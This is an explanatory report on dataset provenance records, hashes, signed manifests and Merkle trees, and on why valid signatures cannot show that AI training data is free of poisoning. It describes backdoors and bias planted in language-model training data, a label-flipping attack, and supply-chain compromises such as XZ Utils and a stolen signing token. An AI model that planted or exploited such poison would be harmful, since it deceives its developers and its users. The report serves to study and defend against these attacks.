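# Dataset provenance and whether it can certify that AI training data is free of poisoning

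## What are dataset provenance and data poisoning?

Dataset provenance is the record of where an AI model's training data came from, who supplied it and what was done to it. This record can be a single paragraph in a company's documentation or a detailed log with cryptographic signatures that outsiders can check. Data poisoning is deliberately adding or altering training data so that the model behaves as an attacker wants.

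Security agencies recommend provenance records partly to protect against poisoning. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, advises organisations to trace the origins of their data and log its path through the AI system. It also recommends a signed ledger that allows entries to be added but not changed or removed, because this "helps identify sources of maliciously modified data".

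Suppose a developer has a complete history of its training data, with a valid signature on every entry, and a customer such as a hospital asks whether the data is free of poisoning. Whether the developer can say yes based on that history depends on what the signatures verify and how a model learns from its data.

### How a model learns from data

Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study of how attackers might compromise large AI models, stresses that these models instead learn their behaviour from patterns in examples.

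A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program feeds the model text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, the model computes how likely every possible token is to come next, and the program adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more likely. After trillions of these adjustments, the model can plausibly continue almost any text. An image classifier learns in much the same way from labelled pictures, but it predicts the label instead of the next token.

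Training on a planted sentence changes a model's parameters in the same way as training on an ordinary one, regardless of who wrote it or why. Afterwards, the planted sentence isn't stored in any single place in the model. Banerjee and Aarne say that security tools can flag malicious code in a conventional program, whereas poison becomes part of the model's learned behaviour and is hard to find there.

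### Where the data comes in

Data enters in several stages, and different people supply it at each.

Pretraining comes first and takes by far the most data. The model learns general patterns from mostly unlabelled material. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters might need 11 trillion tokens. No developer can read that much, and much of it comes from the public web, so it includes material from millions of strangers who never agreed to supply it. Some developers then add a shorter stage on selected material. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open language model of that name, describes a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, some of them from synthetic datasets.

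Fine-tuning adapts the pretrained model to particular work, such as answering questions politely or using a computer terminal. It uses far fewer examples than pretraining, and developers choose them far more deliberately. Training on human feedback usually follows. People compare two answers to the same request, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe for these later stages, used 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and then 150,000 pairs of accepted and rejected answers.

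Researchers disagree about how exposed this later data is to attack. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, regard it as usually private and safe. Banerjee and Aarne agree that an attacker would mostly need inside access, but they suspect that companies vet this data less strictly than web text because they expect attacks to come from the web. They also note that if a company trains on its users' ratings, outsiders can coax a model into bad answers and give those answers a "thumbs up".

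Synthetic data, which other models generate, can enter at any of these stages. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lists it alongside public internet material and public and private datasets. Because the model that generated the data has its own training data, a full history has to go back at least one more generation. Whether poisoning spreads through synthetic data depends on the attack. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) reports that existing attacks mostly fail to spread. Poisoned content made up less than 0.1% of the synthetic data that poisoned models produced, even when the attacker had poisoned as much as 40% of the first model's training data. The attacker does not control the prompts used to generate the synthetic data, and few of them touch the poisoned subject. The paper also proposes an attack designed to overcome this.

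### What poisoning can do

The simplest aim of data poisoning is to make a model worse. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early 2008 attack on spam filters, in which the attacker sends junk messages containing long runs of words from ordinary correspondence. The filter trains on these messages as examples of spam, learns to associate ordinary words with junk, and blocks so much legitimate mail that it is of little use.

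People have tried something similar against language models. Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* on a campaign that asks website owners to hide links to faulty computer code in their pages, so that programs collecting training data will pick it up. It is unknown whether the campaign has harmed any model. This kind of damage is fairly easy to notice, because a badly degraded model does poorly on standard tests.

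An attacker may instead want to bias a model on some subject while leaving it competent. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted short exchanges praising Citroen over Renault in pretraining data, and did the same for a pair of aircraft makers and a pair of vaccine makers. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Averaged over the three pairs, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did so 52.5% of the time without poison and 71.5% of the time when the planted text made up 0.1% of its pretraining tokens. Clean fine-tuning removed most of the bias, after which the poisoned model scored 54.0% and its clean counterpart 51.3%. This is somewhat reassuring, but they tested only small models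 and one fine-tuning recipe.

An attacker may also want wrong results on only a handful of chosen inputs, which Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning. They mention a real incident that fits this description fairly well, in which someone submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family to a popular virus-sharing platform, and the malware classification service VirusTotal began to misclassify that family.

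A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of a classifier's training images and changed their labels to a class they had picked. The classifier learned to put any image with the patch into that class, and it handled other images normally.

Backdoors make it hard to vouch for a model, because a customer who tests a backdoored model on ordinary inputs will see ordinary results. Backdoors can also survive further training. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of small language models, then trained the models on clean data into agents that operate a computer. The agents still showed the planted behaviour when the trigger appeared, and almost never otherwise. The poisoned share can be much smaller, and in an earlier experiment 250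 documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

Banerjee and Aarne add a more speculative possibility called a secret loyalty, in which a model works for the attacker's interests across many situations without needing a trigger. They think current models lack the ability to do this but later ones may have it.

### The vocabulary of records

Provenance records vary widely in detail. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 describes the non-public datasets the company obtained from third parties only as "covering diverse domains and content types". A very detailed record might list every file, the person or device that supplied it, the date it was collected and each later edit. Both count as provenance records, and neither has to be signed.

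The cryptographic part of provenance uses hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. The same program always computes the same hash from the same data, and in practice any change to the data, even to one comma, produces a different hash. A curator can therefore publish a dataset's hash, and a downloader can recompute it and compare the two. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for given data, but that anyone can check with the matching public key. The NSA guidance recommends that organisations sign the original version of a dataset and that anyone who later revises it sign the revision.

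Hashes and signatures support two properties, integrity and authenticity, which guarantee less than their names suggest. From here on, integrity means only that data has not changed since a stated moment. A file that was already poisoned when it was hashed therefore has integrity as long as it stays unchanged. Authenticity means that someone signed the data with a key belonging to the named party.

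Other writers use "integrity" more broadly. The NSA guidance quotes an official American definition that first covers how far people can trust data based on its provenance and how well it fits with other data, and then gives the narrow sense, for data in transit. Banerjee and Aarne use "AI integrity" to mean that a whole system is free from secret or unauthorised modifications. Because the term has several meanings, a supplier can truthfully say that a dataset "has integrity" and still lead a buyer to believe more than the supplier has shown.

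### Five claims that people run together

Take a made-up case. A supplier sells a developer a file of 50,000 posts from a motoring forum, and the developer uses it to train a model. Someone who wants to reassure the customer might make any of these claims:

1. **The data is unchanged.** The file on the developer's disk is identical to the one that existed at a stated moment, for instance the day the supplier published its hash.
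2. **A named party signed it.** The signature checks out against a public key that belongs to the supplier.
3. **It came from the stated origin.** People really did post these texts on that forum. The supplier did not make them up or have a model write them.
4. **The developer trained this model on it.** The model that the customer uses came out of a training run on this file and, if the claim is to reassure anybody, on no undeclared data besides.
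5. **It contains nothing malicious.** Nobody planted posts in the file in order to steer the model.

These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not support another. Anybody can compute a hash, so a matching hash doesn't show who vouches for the file. A supplier can validly sign 50,000 invented posts. Even if all the posts really came from the forum, a carmaker's publicist may have written forty of them. A developer can also keep flawless records for one file and train on another. Conversely, an unsigned file of unknown origin may be harmless.

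In practice, too, a dataset can have good records and still contain poison. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open language model whose developers deliberately put a very small number of poison examples into its pretraining data to study whether the effects would last through later training. They chose harmless behaviours for the poison to teach, documented what they had done and published the examples.

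The claim that a file contains nothing malicious also differs from the other four because it concerns purpose rather than events, such as who signed, where a text appeared, or which file went into a training run. A sincere Citroen enthusiast and a paid publicist could post exactly the same sentence. The two posts would have the same hash and the same effect on the model, and nobody could tell them apart by inspecting the text. The customer presumably cares less about the motive than about how the post will change the model's behavior, but a record of origin establishes neither.

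The NSA document recommends checking provenance during collection "to help ensure that only accurate and reliable data is used", which treats where data came from as a guide to what is in it. This is partly reasonable, because text from a publisher with editors is less likely to contain planted material than text from an open comment section. But origin is only evidence about likelihood, and the same agencies also want buyers to consider demanding formal certification that datasets and models are free from known compromised data. The document is more cautious about content credentials, a type of signed metadata attached to media files. It quotes a warning that the metadata alone does not let anyone determine whether the content is "true".

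The customer was asking about malicious content. The developer's files mostly contain evidence that the data is unchanged and that named parties signed it, along with the suppliers' own statements about where it came from. The rest of this report examines how strong the evidence for each of the five claims can be made, and whether evidence for the first four also supports the last.

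## How is the origin of a dataset recorded and signed?

Most provenance records are descriptions that the dataset's creator writes and publishes with the data. They contain no cryptography, and readers decide whether to believe them. Stronger methods make the description machine-readable, use hashes to tie it to the exact contents of the files, add a signature, and record the result in a log that nobody can alter without detection.

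### Written documentation

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. In it, the dataset's creator answers questions about why they made the dataset, what is in it, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, how they distribute it and who maintains it.

A datasheet for the example file of motoring forum posts would name the forum, give the dates of the posts and record whether the supplier had removed duplicates or advertisements. A buyer who learns from it that anyone could post without an account has a reason to look harder for planted text. But the answers are free text, which software cannot easily compare across hundreds of datasets. Nothing ties the datasheet to the file either, so if someone later replaced a hundred posts, the datasheet would not show the change.

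The Data Provenance Standards deal with the first of these problems by giving everyone the same fields to fill in. The Data & Trust Alliance, an association of large companies, wrote them. Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists the eight areas they cover:

- source, meaning where the data originated
- lineage, meaning what has happened to it since
- legal rights
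- privacy and protection
- recency, meaning when someone generated the data
- data type, including how someone generated it
- intended use
- restrictions

According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of a third-party demonstration project, version 1.0.0 divides the eight areas into 22 fields, with eight on the source, six on how the data came about and eight on its use. Half of the areas concern what a buyer may or should do with the data, which matters more to lawyers than to anyone checking for poisoning. Source, lineage and data type are more useful for that check and can reveal, for instance, that another model wrote the text.

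The standards body OASIS is now turning the fields into a formal specification. Its *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened a first committee draft, dated 7 May, to public review until 12 June. The draft comes with schemas, files that let a program check whether a supplier has filled in the fields in the right format. A program can reject a record with an empty source field, but the format check cannot establish whether a stated source is true.

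### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is an inventory of the components in a program. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, a company with good inventories can look up which of its products contain it. An AI bill of materials also includes datasets and models, so a developer who learns that a dataset contained poisoned data can look up which models were trained on it.

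SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for software inventories, both have extensions for AI, but Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) consider them inadequate for datasets in *TAIBOM*. They say that SPDX treats a dataset as a generic file and cannot record whether it was used for training or testing. They also say that CycloneDX has a component type for data but cannot show how datasets relate to each other or bind one to a particular model. Their main complaint is that neither format cryptographically links a dataset, the model trained on it and the descriptions of both. They criticize model cards, the descriptive pages that developers publish with their models, even more strongly because developers write these themselves and nobody checks them.

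Safronov and colleagues are promoting a rival format, and their comparison is a little severe. Their summary table gives SPDX and CycloneDX no credit for detecting changes to a dataset, although their own text grants that both formats can hold file hashes. The table makes more sense if one asks who could change the hash. A hash in an unsigned inventory will reveal a damaged download, but an attacker who can edit the dataset may well be able to edit the inventory too. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* makes the same point about version 2.3 of SPDX, whose files carry no signature. (C2PA is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group behind content credentials.)

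TAIBOM (Trusted AI Bill of Materials) adds the missing signatures. Each training dataset gets an entry with its hash, address, time of last access and licence. A "data pack" groups the datasets for one training run, and a further entry links that pack and the training code to the resulting parameters. The parties involved sign all of these, so a customer can follow signed hashes from the finished model back to the data.

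Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that "trusted" in their sense depends on honest dataset providers and well-protected signing keys. They also acknowledge that TAIBOM has no procedure yet for withdrawing signed statements that rest on a dataset later found to be poisoned. This gap matters because tracing affected models is a large part of the reason for keeping such an inventory. They are also concerned about the work of signing petabytes of data, and suggest hashing only a sample of the blocks. This would save time, but an attacker who knew which blocks were sampled could edit the others undetected.

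### Signed manifests and logs

The idea of signing training data is a few years older than TAIBOM. Stokes, England and Kane, in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021), took a Microsoft system for authenticating news photos and videos and adapted it to datasets, software and models. It uses a manifest, a signed file that lists a dataset's parts, their hashes and statements about them. The procedure runs as follows:

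1. The dataset's creator computes hashes of the data and the labels. The creator puts them in a manifest together with an identifier, the address of the master copy and pointers to any earlier datasets from which this one derives.
2. The creator signs the manifest with a secret key and publishes it.
3. The creator also enters the manifest, or its hash, in a public ledger and gets a receipt.
4. Before training, the developer checks the signature with the creator's public key, recomputes the hashes from the files and compares them with the manifest.
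5. After training, the developer makes and signs a manifest for the model, with pointers back to the manifests of the datasets.

In step 4 the developer has to know who owns the public key. Stokes and colleagues rely on X.509 certificates for this, the kind that web browsers use to recognise a bank's website. In each certificate, a company called a certificate authority confirms that a key belongs to a named party, but it does not vouch for the data.

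The ledger in step 3 makes backdating detectable. The date on an ordinary signature comes from the signer's computer, and a dishonest signer can set the clock to any date. A supplier who found something embarrassing in a dataset could remove it, sign the new version with last year's date and deny that the old version existed. In an append-only log, such as the ledger the NSA guidance recommends, the first manifest stays in place, and everybody can see that the second came later. An independent time-stamping service can also certify the date, but it doesn't by itself create a public record of every version.

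Stokes and colleagues present this approach as an alternative to statistical detectors, which sometimes flag clean data or miss poisoned data. A hash comparison almost never makes these errors, but it only detects changes made after the dataset was hashed. The attackers they describe are insiders and people who intercept a download, both of whom alter a dataset after its creator has hashed it.

They also hoped that their requirements would help to extend standards such as C2PA's to machine learning. C2PA's guidance cites their paper and follows it closely. If the dataset is one file, a single manifest holds its hash. For a dataset of many files, the manifest can hold a collection hash list, which gives the address and hash of each file. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, has supported such lists since November 2023. The guidance suggests separate lists for the training,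 test and evaluation portions, because an attacker can do damage by moving examples between them, or even by changing the order in which examples are used in training.

C2PA calls the materials used to make a file its ingredients. A photo montage has the original photos as ingredients, and a trained model likewise has its datasets. A fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. The guidance also recommends a manifest for each checkpoint (a saved intermediate state of the model), listing the previous checkpoint and the data used since then as ingredients. In principle, a customer could use these manifests to trace the whole training history, but the ingredient lists are the developer's own statements, and whether anyone can prove them is a separate question.

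Cameras and editing programs can usually write a manifest into the image file. Doing this to a training file would often break the program that reads it, so under the guidance, the manifest goes in a sidecar file, a separate file that travels with the data. In Stokes and colleagues' scheme, the manifest for `training.csv` is named `training.csv.man` and sits in the same folder. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, dated 5 January 2026, loosens the restriction a little by allowing manifests inside plain text documents, though this may suit a single article better than a table of a million rows.

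Under the C2PA specification, a developer who uses a signed file as an ingredient can remove some statements from the file's manifest, but must disclose the removal and can't remove the content hashes or the history of actions. Since version 2.0, released in January 2024, C2PA has intended its default list of trusted keys for hardware and software products, not for people or organisations. A signature that passes against this list may therefore identify the program that produced the manifest rather than the company that sold the data, which is what a buyer wants to know. The buyer can, and probably should, add its own list of suppliers' keys.

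### Merkle trees

A collection hash list for a million records holds a million hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 32 megabytes, and anyone who wants to check one record against the signature needs the whole list. A Merkle tree avoids this. Take a dataset with only eight records:

1. Compute a hash of each record. Call these H1 to H8.
2. Join H1 and H2 end to end and hash the result, which gives H12. Do the same with the other pairs to get H34, H56 and H78.
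3. Join and hash H12 and H34 to get H1234, and H56 and H78 to get H5678.
4. Join and hash those two. The result is a single hash at the top of the tree, called the root.

The dataset's creator only has to sign the root. If somebody then changes the label on record 3, H3 changes, and so do H34, H1234 and the root, which no longer matches the signed one. This change is detectable only if H3 is computed partly from the label. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) therefore computes each bottom hash from the record's identifier, its label, and the hashes of its sound file and of the features extracted from it.

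The tree also allows short proofs that a record belongs to the dataset. For record 3, the holder provides the record along with H4, H12 and H5678. The checker hashes the record to get H3, hashes H3 with H4 to get H34, hashes H12 with H34 to get H1234, and hashes that with H5678. If the result equals the signed root, the record was in the dataset when the creator signed it. To cheat, the holder would need a different record that leads to the same root, and nobody knows a feasible way to find one if the hash function is sound.

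Proving that one record belongs to a dataset of eight takes three hashes, and each doubling of the dataset adds one more. A dataset of a million records (2²⁰ = 1,048,576) therefore takes about 20 hashes. Those hashes total 640 bytes, compared with 32 megabytes for the hashes of all the records. The checker never sees the other records, which helps when they are confidential.

Dahme built a tree like this to stop an attack that ordinary testing would miss. In a dataset of about 9,600 recordings of Melbourne traffic, Dahme relabelled 48 recordings of trucks as cars. A small classifier trained on the result mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars, but its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6% because trucks made up less than 3% of the recordings. With the tree in place, the training program recomputes the root before loading any data and stops if even one label has changed. Dahme also lists a compromised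 labelling company as a possible attacker, but the tree can detect that company's label changes only if they happen after the root is created.

Dahme recommends publishing the root in an append-only log and signing it with a method designed to withstand quantum computers. A model's history may matter for a decade or more, and anyone who can break today's signature methods by then could forge old provenance records. Such a forgery would be much harder to pass off as genuine if the real root had been in a public log since the original date.

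### Making it fast enough

Signing a dataset is quick because the signature covers only a short hash, but computing that hash is slower because it requires reading all the data. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) measured up to 26 seconds for an ordinary processor to hash the 8.6-gigabyte model GPT-2 XL, or roughly 330 megabytes per second. At that speed, a million two-kilobyte instruction records would take about six seconds. The 11 trillion tokens of a large pretraining run, at around four bytes each, would take one processor about a day and a half, but many machines can share the work if the hashes form a Merkle tree.

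A single check at delivery is therefore practical. Gan and Ghodsi want developers to check the data every time they load it, because an insider can change files that have been in storage for months. They mention an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's models. Checking at every load is harder because it takes time away from training. Training programs also shuffle their data, so one batch may contain records from a dozen suppliers in random order, but a Merkle tree requires every record to be in its proper place.

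Sentry moves the work to the graphics processors that do the training and uses a different construction for datasets, called a lattice hash. It turns each record into a list of 32 numbers, each between 0 and 65,535. It then adds the lists position by position, and whenever a sum passes 65,535 it drops the overflow. Written as a formula, the total for a set of records M₁ to Mₖ is

h(M₁) + h(M₂) + … + h(Mₖ) mod 2¹⁶

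where h is the function that turns a record into its list of numbers. A sum comes out the same in any order, so shuffling does no harm. The program keeps one running total per supplier, adds each record to the right total as it passes through, and at the end compares every total with the one that the supplier signed. If a supplier withdraws a record, the program can subtract it without starting again.

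Gan and Ghodsi tested this on 50,000 small images and 40,000 short texts, with 16 suppliers. Loading, checking and preparing the data ran up to 27 times as fast as on an ordinary processor for the images and up to 10 times as fast for the texts. With small batches, Sentry cut checking from 41% to 13% of the total time for images and from 76% to 5% for texts. Checking was only 15% slower with 128 suppliers than with one, and verifying all 128 signatures took about an eighth of a second.

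These are good numbers, although both datasets are tiny by pretraining standards. The design also has limitations. The totals are complete only after the last record has been processed, so if a developer checks during training, the model will have learned from any altered data before the check detects it, and the developer will have to throw that work away. Because the totals ignore order, they cannot reveal that someone has rearranged the data, which C2PA's guidance counts as a possible attack. And as Gan and Ghodsi describe the design, an image's hash covers the picture but not its label, so 48 relabelled truck images would pass the check unless the developer added the label to the hash, as Dahme does.

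### A purchase from 20 suppliers

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on one million purchased instruction records, each containing a request and a good answer. Twenty suppliers deliver 50,000 records each. Before one of them, Supplier 14, signs its file, somebody there, possibly a freelance writer, adds 250 records that plant a backdoor. The company may not know about them. They make up 0.5% of Supplier 14's batch and 0.025% of the whole purchase.

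Everyone follows the best practice described so far. Each supplier fills in the Data Provenance Standards fields, builds a Merkle tree over its 50,000 records and signs a manifest containing the fields and the root. The developer checks the 20 signatures and recomputes the 20 roots from the delivered files, and they all match. It then builds a small tree on top of the 20 roots and signs a manifest for the combined dataset. After fine-tuning, it signs another for the model. All the manifests go into an append-only log.

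| Provenance record | Number | Signed by | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier manifest | 20 | Each supplier | Root over 50,000 records, and the supplier's description of their source, lineage and permitted use |
| Dataset manifest | 1 | Developer | The 20 supplier roots, and one root over all million records |
| Model manifest | 1 | Developer | Hash of the finished model, with the base model and the dataset as ingredients |
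| Log receipt | 22 | Operator of the log | Proof that a manifest entered the log, and in what order |

The purchase produces 22 signed manifests. Anyone with the developer's root can check that a particular record was part of the purchase by means of 21 hashes, 16 to climb from the record to its supplier's root and five more to reach the top. (A single tree over the million records would need 20. The extra one comes from building the tree in two parts.)

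If one of the developer's own employees had added the 250 records after delivery, Supplier 14's root would not have matched, and the developer would have known before training began. But the poisoned records are at the bottom of Supplier 14's tree, each with a valid proof of membership. Every signature is genuine and every root matches. It remains open what the developer can infer about the records themselves from these valid signatures.

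### Who uses these methods

Real suppliers appear to be far less diligent than the 20 in the example. Companies have shown most interest in the descriptive standards, which are also the weakest. CMS Critic reported that the Data & Trust Alliance tested its standards with more than 50 organisations before releasing version 1.0.0. IBM helped to write them and tried them out in its internal process for clearing datasets for use. OASIS lists chairs from Cisco, IBM and Microsoft for its committee. But a company can sit on a committee or run a trial without requiring every supplier to deliver a complete record, let alone a signed one.

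Hugging Face, where many developers publish and download models and datasets, provides model cards that can include a checksum, or hash, for each file. Gan and Ghodsi note that the checksum appears only if the uploader supplies it, and that users have no certain way to verify the information on the card. They wrote in 2025 that existing machine learning systems lacked any verification of authenticity. The claim is sweeping, and they were proposing a remedy, but public counterexamples for training data are hard to find. C2PA's guidance links to a sample dataset with signed manifests, but the sample contains one video file for each of its three portions.

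AI developers may keep much better provenance records than they publish. Anthropic, for example, publicly describes its third-party datasets in a single phrase, which leaves unclear whether it requires signed manifests from suppliers. Customers can find out only if the developer chooses to show them or a law requires it.

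## What does a valid signature on a dataset prove?

The developer who bought from 20 suppliers has 22 valid manifests and would like to tell its customer that the million records are free of poisoning. To get from one to the other, it needs six premises about each supplier's file:

1. The hash matches, so this is the file that the signature covers.
2. The public key belongs to the supplier.
3. Nobody had stolen the secret key.
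4. The supplier's account of where the data came from is true.
5. The supplier and everyone upstream were honest and careful.
6. The data was harmless when the supplier signed it.

Cryptographic checks show whether the data matches the hash in the manifest and that whoever signed the manifest could use the secret key. The developer has to trust a certificate authority to confirm that the key belongs to the supplier, and trust the supplier to prevent its theft. To judge whether the manifest is accurate, the people involved were honest and the data is harmless, the developer has to rely on the supplier's word and whatever else it knows about the supplier.

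If the data was harmless when the supplier signed it, and the matching hash shows that it hasn't changed since, the developer can conclude that it is still harmless. The argument's other premises are only reasons to believe that the data was harmless when signed. They aren't conclusive, because an honest and careful company can sign poisoned records that it has no means of recognising.

Stokes and colleagues reused the trust model from their news media system unchanged. They argued that dataset signers are easier to identify than photo or video signers because there are far fewer datasets. They are probably right about identity. But a newspaper that signs a photo can usually say who took it, whereas the signer of a dataset may have collected the work of thousands of strangers, in which case we learn much less about the contents from knowing who signed it.

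### The 250 poisoned records

Somebody added the 250 backdoor records before Supplier 14 signed its file, so the hash and the signature are both valid. The supplier's certificate is also current, nobody has stolen the secret key, and a program confirms that every provenance field has an entry in the right format.

A poisoned dataset can still come with an accurate account of its origin. If the manifest says contractors wrote the records, and one of those contractors, a freelance writer, poisoned them, the manifest is still true. The argument that a valid signature means clean data fails only because it assumes the contributors were honest, which none of these checks test.

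The other 19 files give the same results, so the checks can't help the developer tell a file that was poisoned before signing from a clean one. Suppose the developer puts the chance of such poisoning at 2% for each supplier. A valid signature leaves it at 2%. If the suppliers are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 files was poisoned before signing is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, both before and after the developer verifies the signatures. The checks do nearly eliminate the risk that somebody altered a file after its supplier signed it.

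### A label changed after signing

Dahme's experiment with traffic recordings shows why that other risk matters. The 48 trucks relabelled as cars were only 0.5% of the dataset, but they were about 26% of the truck recordings used for training. Such damage to a rare class would be hard to see in overall accuracy, because if the class makes up a fraction β of the data, misclassifying every example in it lowers overall accuracy by at most β.

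In the pipeline that Dahme proposes, each stage signs its output before the next stage uses it. These outputs include the recordings, the label files, the features computed from the sound, and the lists that divide recordings between training and testing. If an employee changes one label from "truck" to "car" after the curator has signed the Merkle root, the recomputed root no longer matches the signed one and training doesn't start. If the curator has kept the intermediate hashes, they can also find the altered record by following the mismatched hashes down from the root, which takes about 14 steps for 9,600 recordings.

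The tree cannot detect changes that the labelling company makes before it hands over its work. Measuring accuracy for each class separately would catch the relabelling whether it happened before or after signing, provided that the labels in the test set are right. Dahme includes this check in the paper's comparison of controls, yet concludes that cryptographic measures are the only reliable defences.

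C2PA's guidance states that the hash in a dataset's manifest can verify that the dataset "has not been modified by a data poisoning attack". This is correct if "modified" means changed after someone computed the hash, as when the employee edits a label. But the same section defines data poisoning as either adding malicious data to a training set or modifying existing data, and the 250 records at Supplier 14 were added before the hash was computed. A buyer would therefore be mistaken to read the statement as an assurance that no poisoning attack has affected the dataset.

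### An insider with a valid key

The best-known software parallel is XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. On 29 March 2024, Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that its official releases contained a backdoor. Larhzu, in *xz backdoor*, confirmed that Jia Tan, a co-maintainer, had created and signed both of the affected releases. (Larhzu is the account name of Lasse Collin, the original maintainer.)

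Anyone who checked those signatures would have correctly found them valid. In a message to a Fedora mailing list, Björn Persson pointed out that Fedora had used the same public key since May 2023, and that the key apparently matched older releases as well as the new ones. Persson suggested that the attacker had either been preparing for a long time or taken over an honest developer's key and accounts. The signatures would have been valid in either case.

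Freund found the backdoor because remote logins were using a lot of processor time and a tool that checks for memory errors was reporting some. Part of the backdoor existed only in the release archives, so a careful comparison with the public source code could have exposed that part. Poisoned training data leaves fewer such clues. A backdoored model needn't run slower than a clean one, and the records a freelancer wrote for Supplier 14 have no earlier public version to compare them with.

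SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for protecting software on the way from source code to user. It explicitly excludes organisations that produce malicious software on purpose, such as the maker of SpySheriff, a supposed anti-spyware program that was itself malicious. An earlier version of the project's threat analysis, *Threats & mitigations*, says such an attack "cannot be directly mitigated through SLSA controls". Customers need some other basis for trust, such as a large community that reads the code, or a producer with enough to lose from a lawsuit or a damaged reputation. The analysis calls this "a judgement call with no straightforward answer".

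SLSA does offer some protection against a single bad employee in an otherwise honest organisation. In November 2025 SLSA (2025) added a "Source Track", which covers how developers write, review and manage code. The equivalent at Supplier 14 would be a rule that a second person must approve every batch. The freelance writer would then need an accomplice or a careless colleague. This is a real obstacle, but the older threat analysis lists reviewers who approve changes without reading them as a problem that SLSA did not address. A signed approval doesn't show how closely anyone looked, and a reviewer with 50,000 instruction records to check might skim them.

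### A stolen credential

An attacker who can't get hired can try to steal the means of signing. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files under the name of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and the attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) reconstructs the attack in three steps:

1. The attackers submitted a proposed change to TanStack's code. An automatic process ran the code in the proposal with the project's own privileges, before anybody had accepted it.
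2. That code planted files in a shared cache, a store of ready-made components that the release process would later load.
3. When the release process ran, the planted files read a login token from the computer's memory. The attackers used it to sign and publish their own packages.

Each malicious package came with a valid attestation, a signed statement of how and where it was built. The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository and its official release process. A customer who insisted on the expected builder would have accepted the packages, because that builder had produced them. Records outside the attestations showed that both release runs that published the packages had ended in failure, but SLSA notes that standard tools for verifying attestations don't check this.

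SLSA argues that Build Level 3, its stricter set of requirements for build systems, would have blocked the attack because it forbids shared caches of this sort and keeps signing credentials out of reach of the code being built. That seems fair, and the same reasoning applies to data. If a supplier's server automatically signs every file in an upload folder, anyone who can write to the folder can get a file signed as the supplier's. Impersonating the supplier is much harder if it keeps the key on a separate machine and signs only after a person has approved the batch.

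If a supplier's signing key is stolen, the supplier can revoke its certificate. The buyer still has to decide which earlier signatures are good, because the thief's signatures look the same as the supplier's. If the supplier can work out when the theft happened, an append-only log can show which manifests were recorded before it.

### What model signing covers

SLSA was written for software, and its closest equivalent for AI is the Model Signing project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The project's tools hash a model's files and sign the hashes, so that a user can tell whether anyone has changed the model since it was signed. Signers can identify themselves in several ways, including with self-signed certificates and plain key pairs. With either of these, no outside party vouches that the key belongs to the named supplier, so the buyer has to verify this separately.

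The project started with models. When it released version 1.0 of its tools, OpenSSF described signatures for datasets as a future extension, and when it launched the specification, OpenSSF listed the sources of training data among the details it still hoped to include. Unless a developer records those sources in some other way, a signed model may come with no information about what went into it. By July 2026, OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) was describing "an unshakeable chain of custody" for models and datasets. The term fits if it is used as it is in court, where it refers to who held the evidence and whether anybody tampered with it. A letter that was forged before the chain began can still have a perfect chain of custody.

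Google (2023), which supported the work, conceded that signing "cannot answer every question" users have about a model, and proposed SLSA as a supplement. But SLSA relies partly on the principle of trusting code over individuals, because people make mistakes or turn malicious, while code is static and anyone can analyse it. This makes a signed history valuable when it leads back to readable source code. AI lacks this advantage because a model's signed history leads back to its training data, which people can read but whose effect on the model they mostly can't predict.

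### A camera that signs a false picture

Even when the supplier is a device, such as a camera that signs pictures as it takes them, a signature may not remove the need to trust a person's account of their origin. Nikon introduced this function for its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025, using C2PA's format. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack had found a way around it.

PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes how Horshack got a certified camera to sign a picture from an uncertified one. Horshack put a memory card holding the picture into the certified camera and used multiple exposure mode, which can combine a stored picture with a new one. Horshack took the new picture with the lens cap on, so it was completely black, and chose a setting in which black adds nothing. The result was effectively the old picture with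 a new signature, and it passed a public verification tool. Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane.

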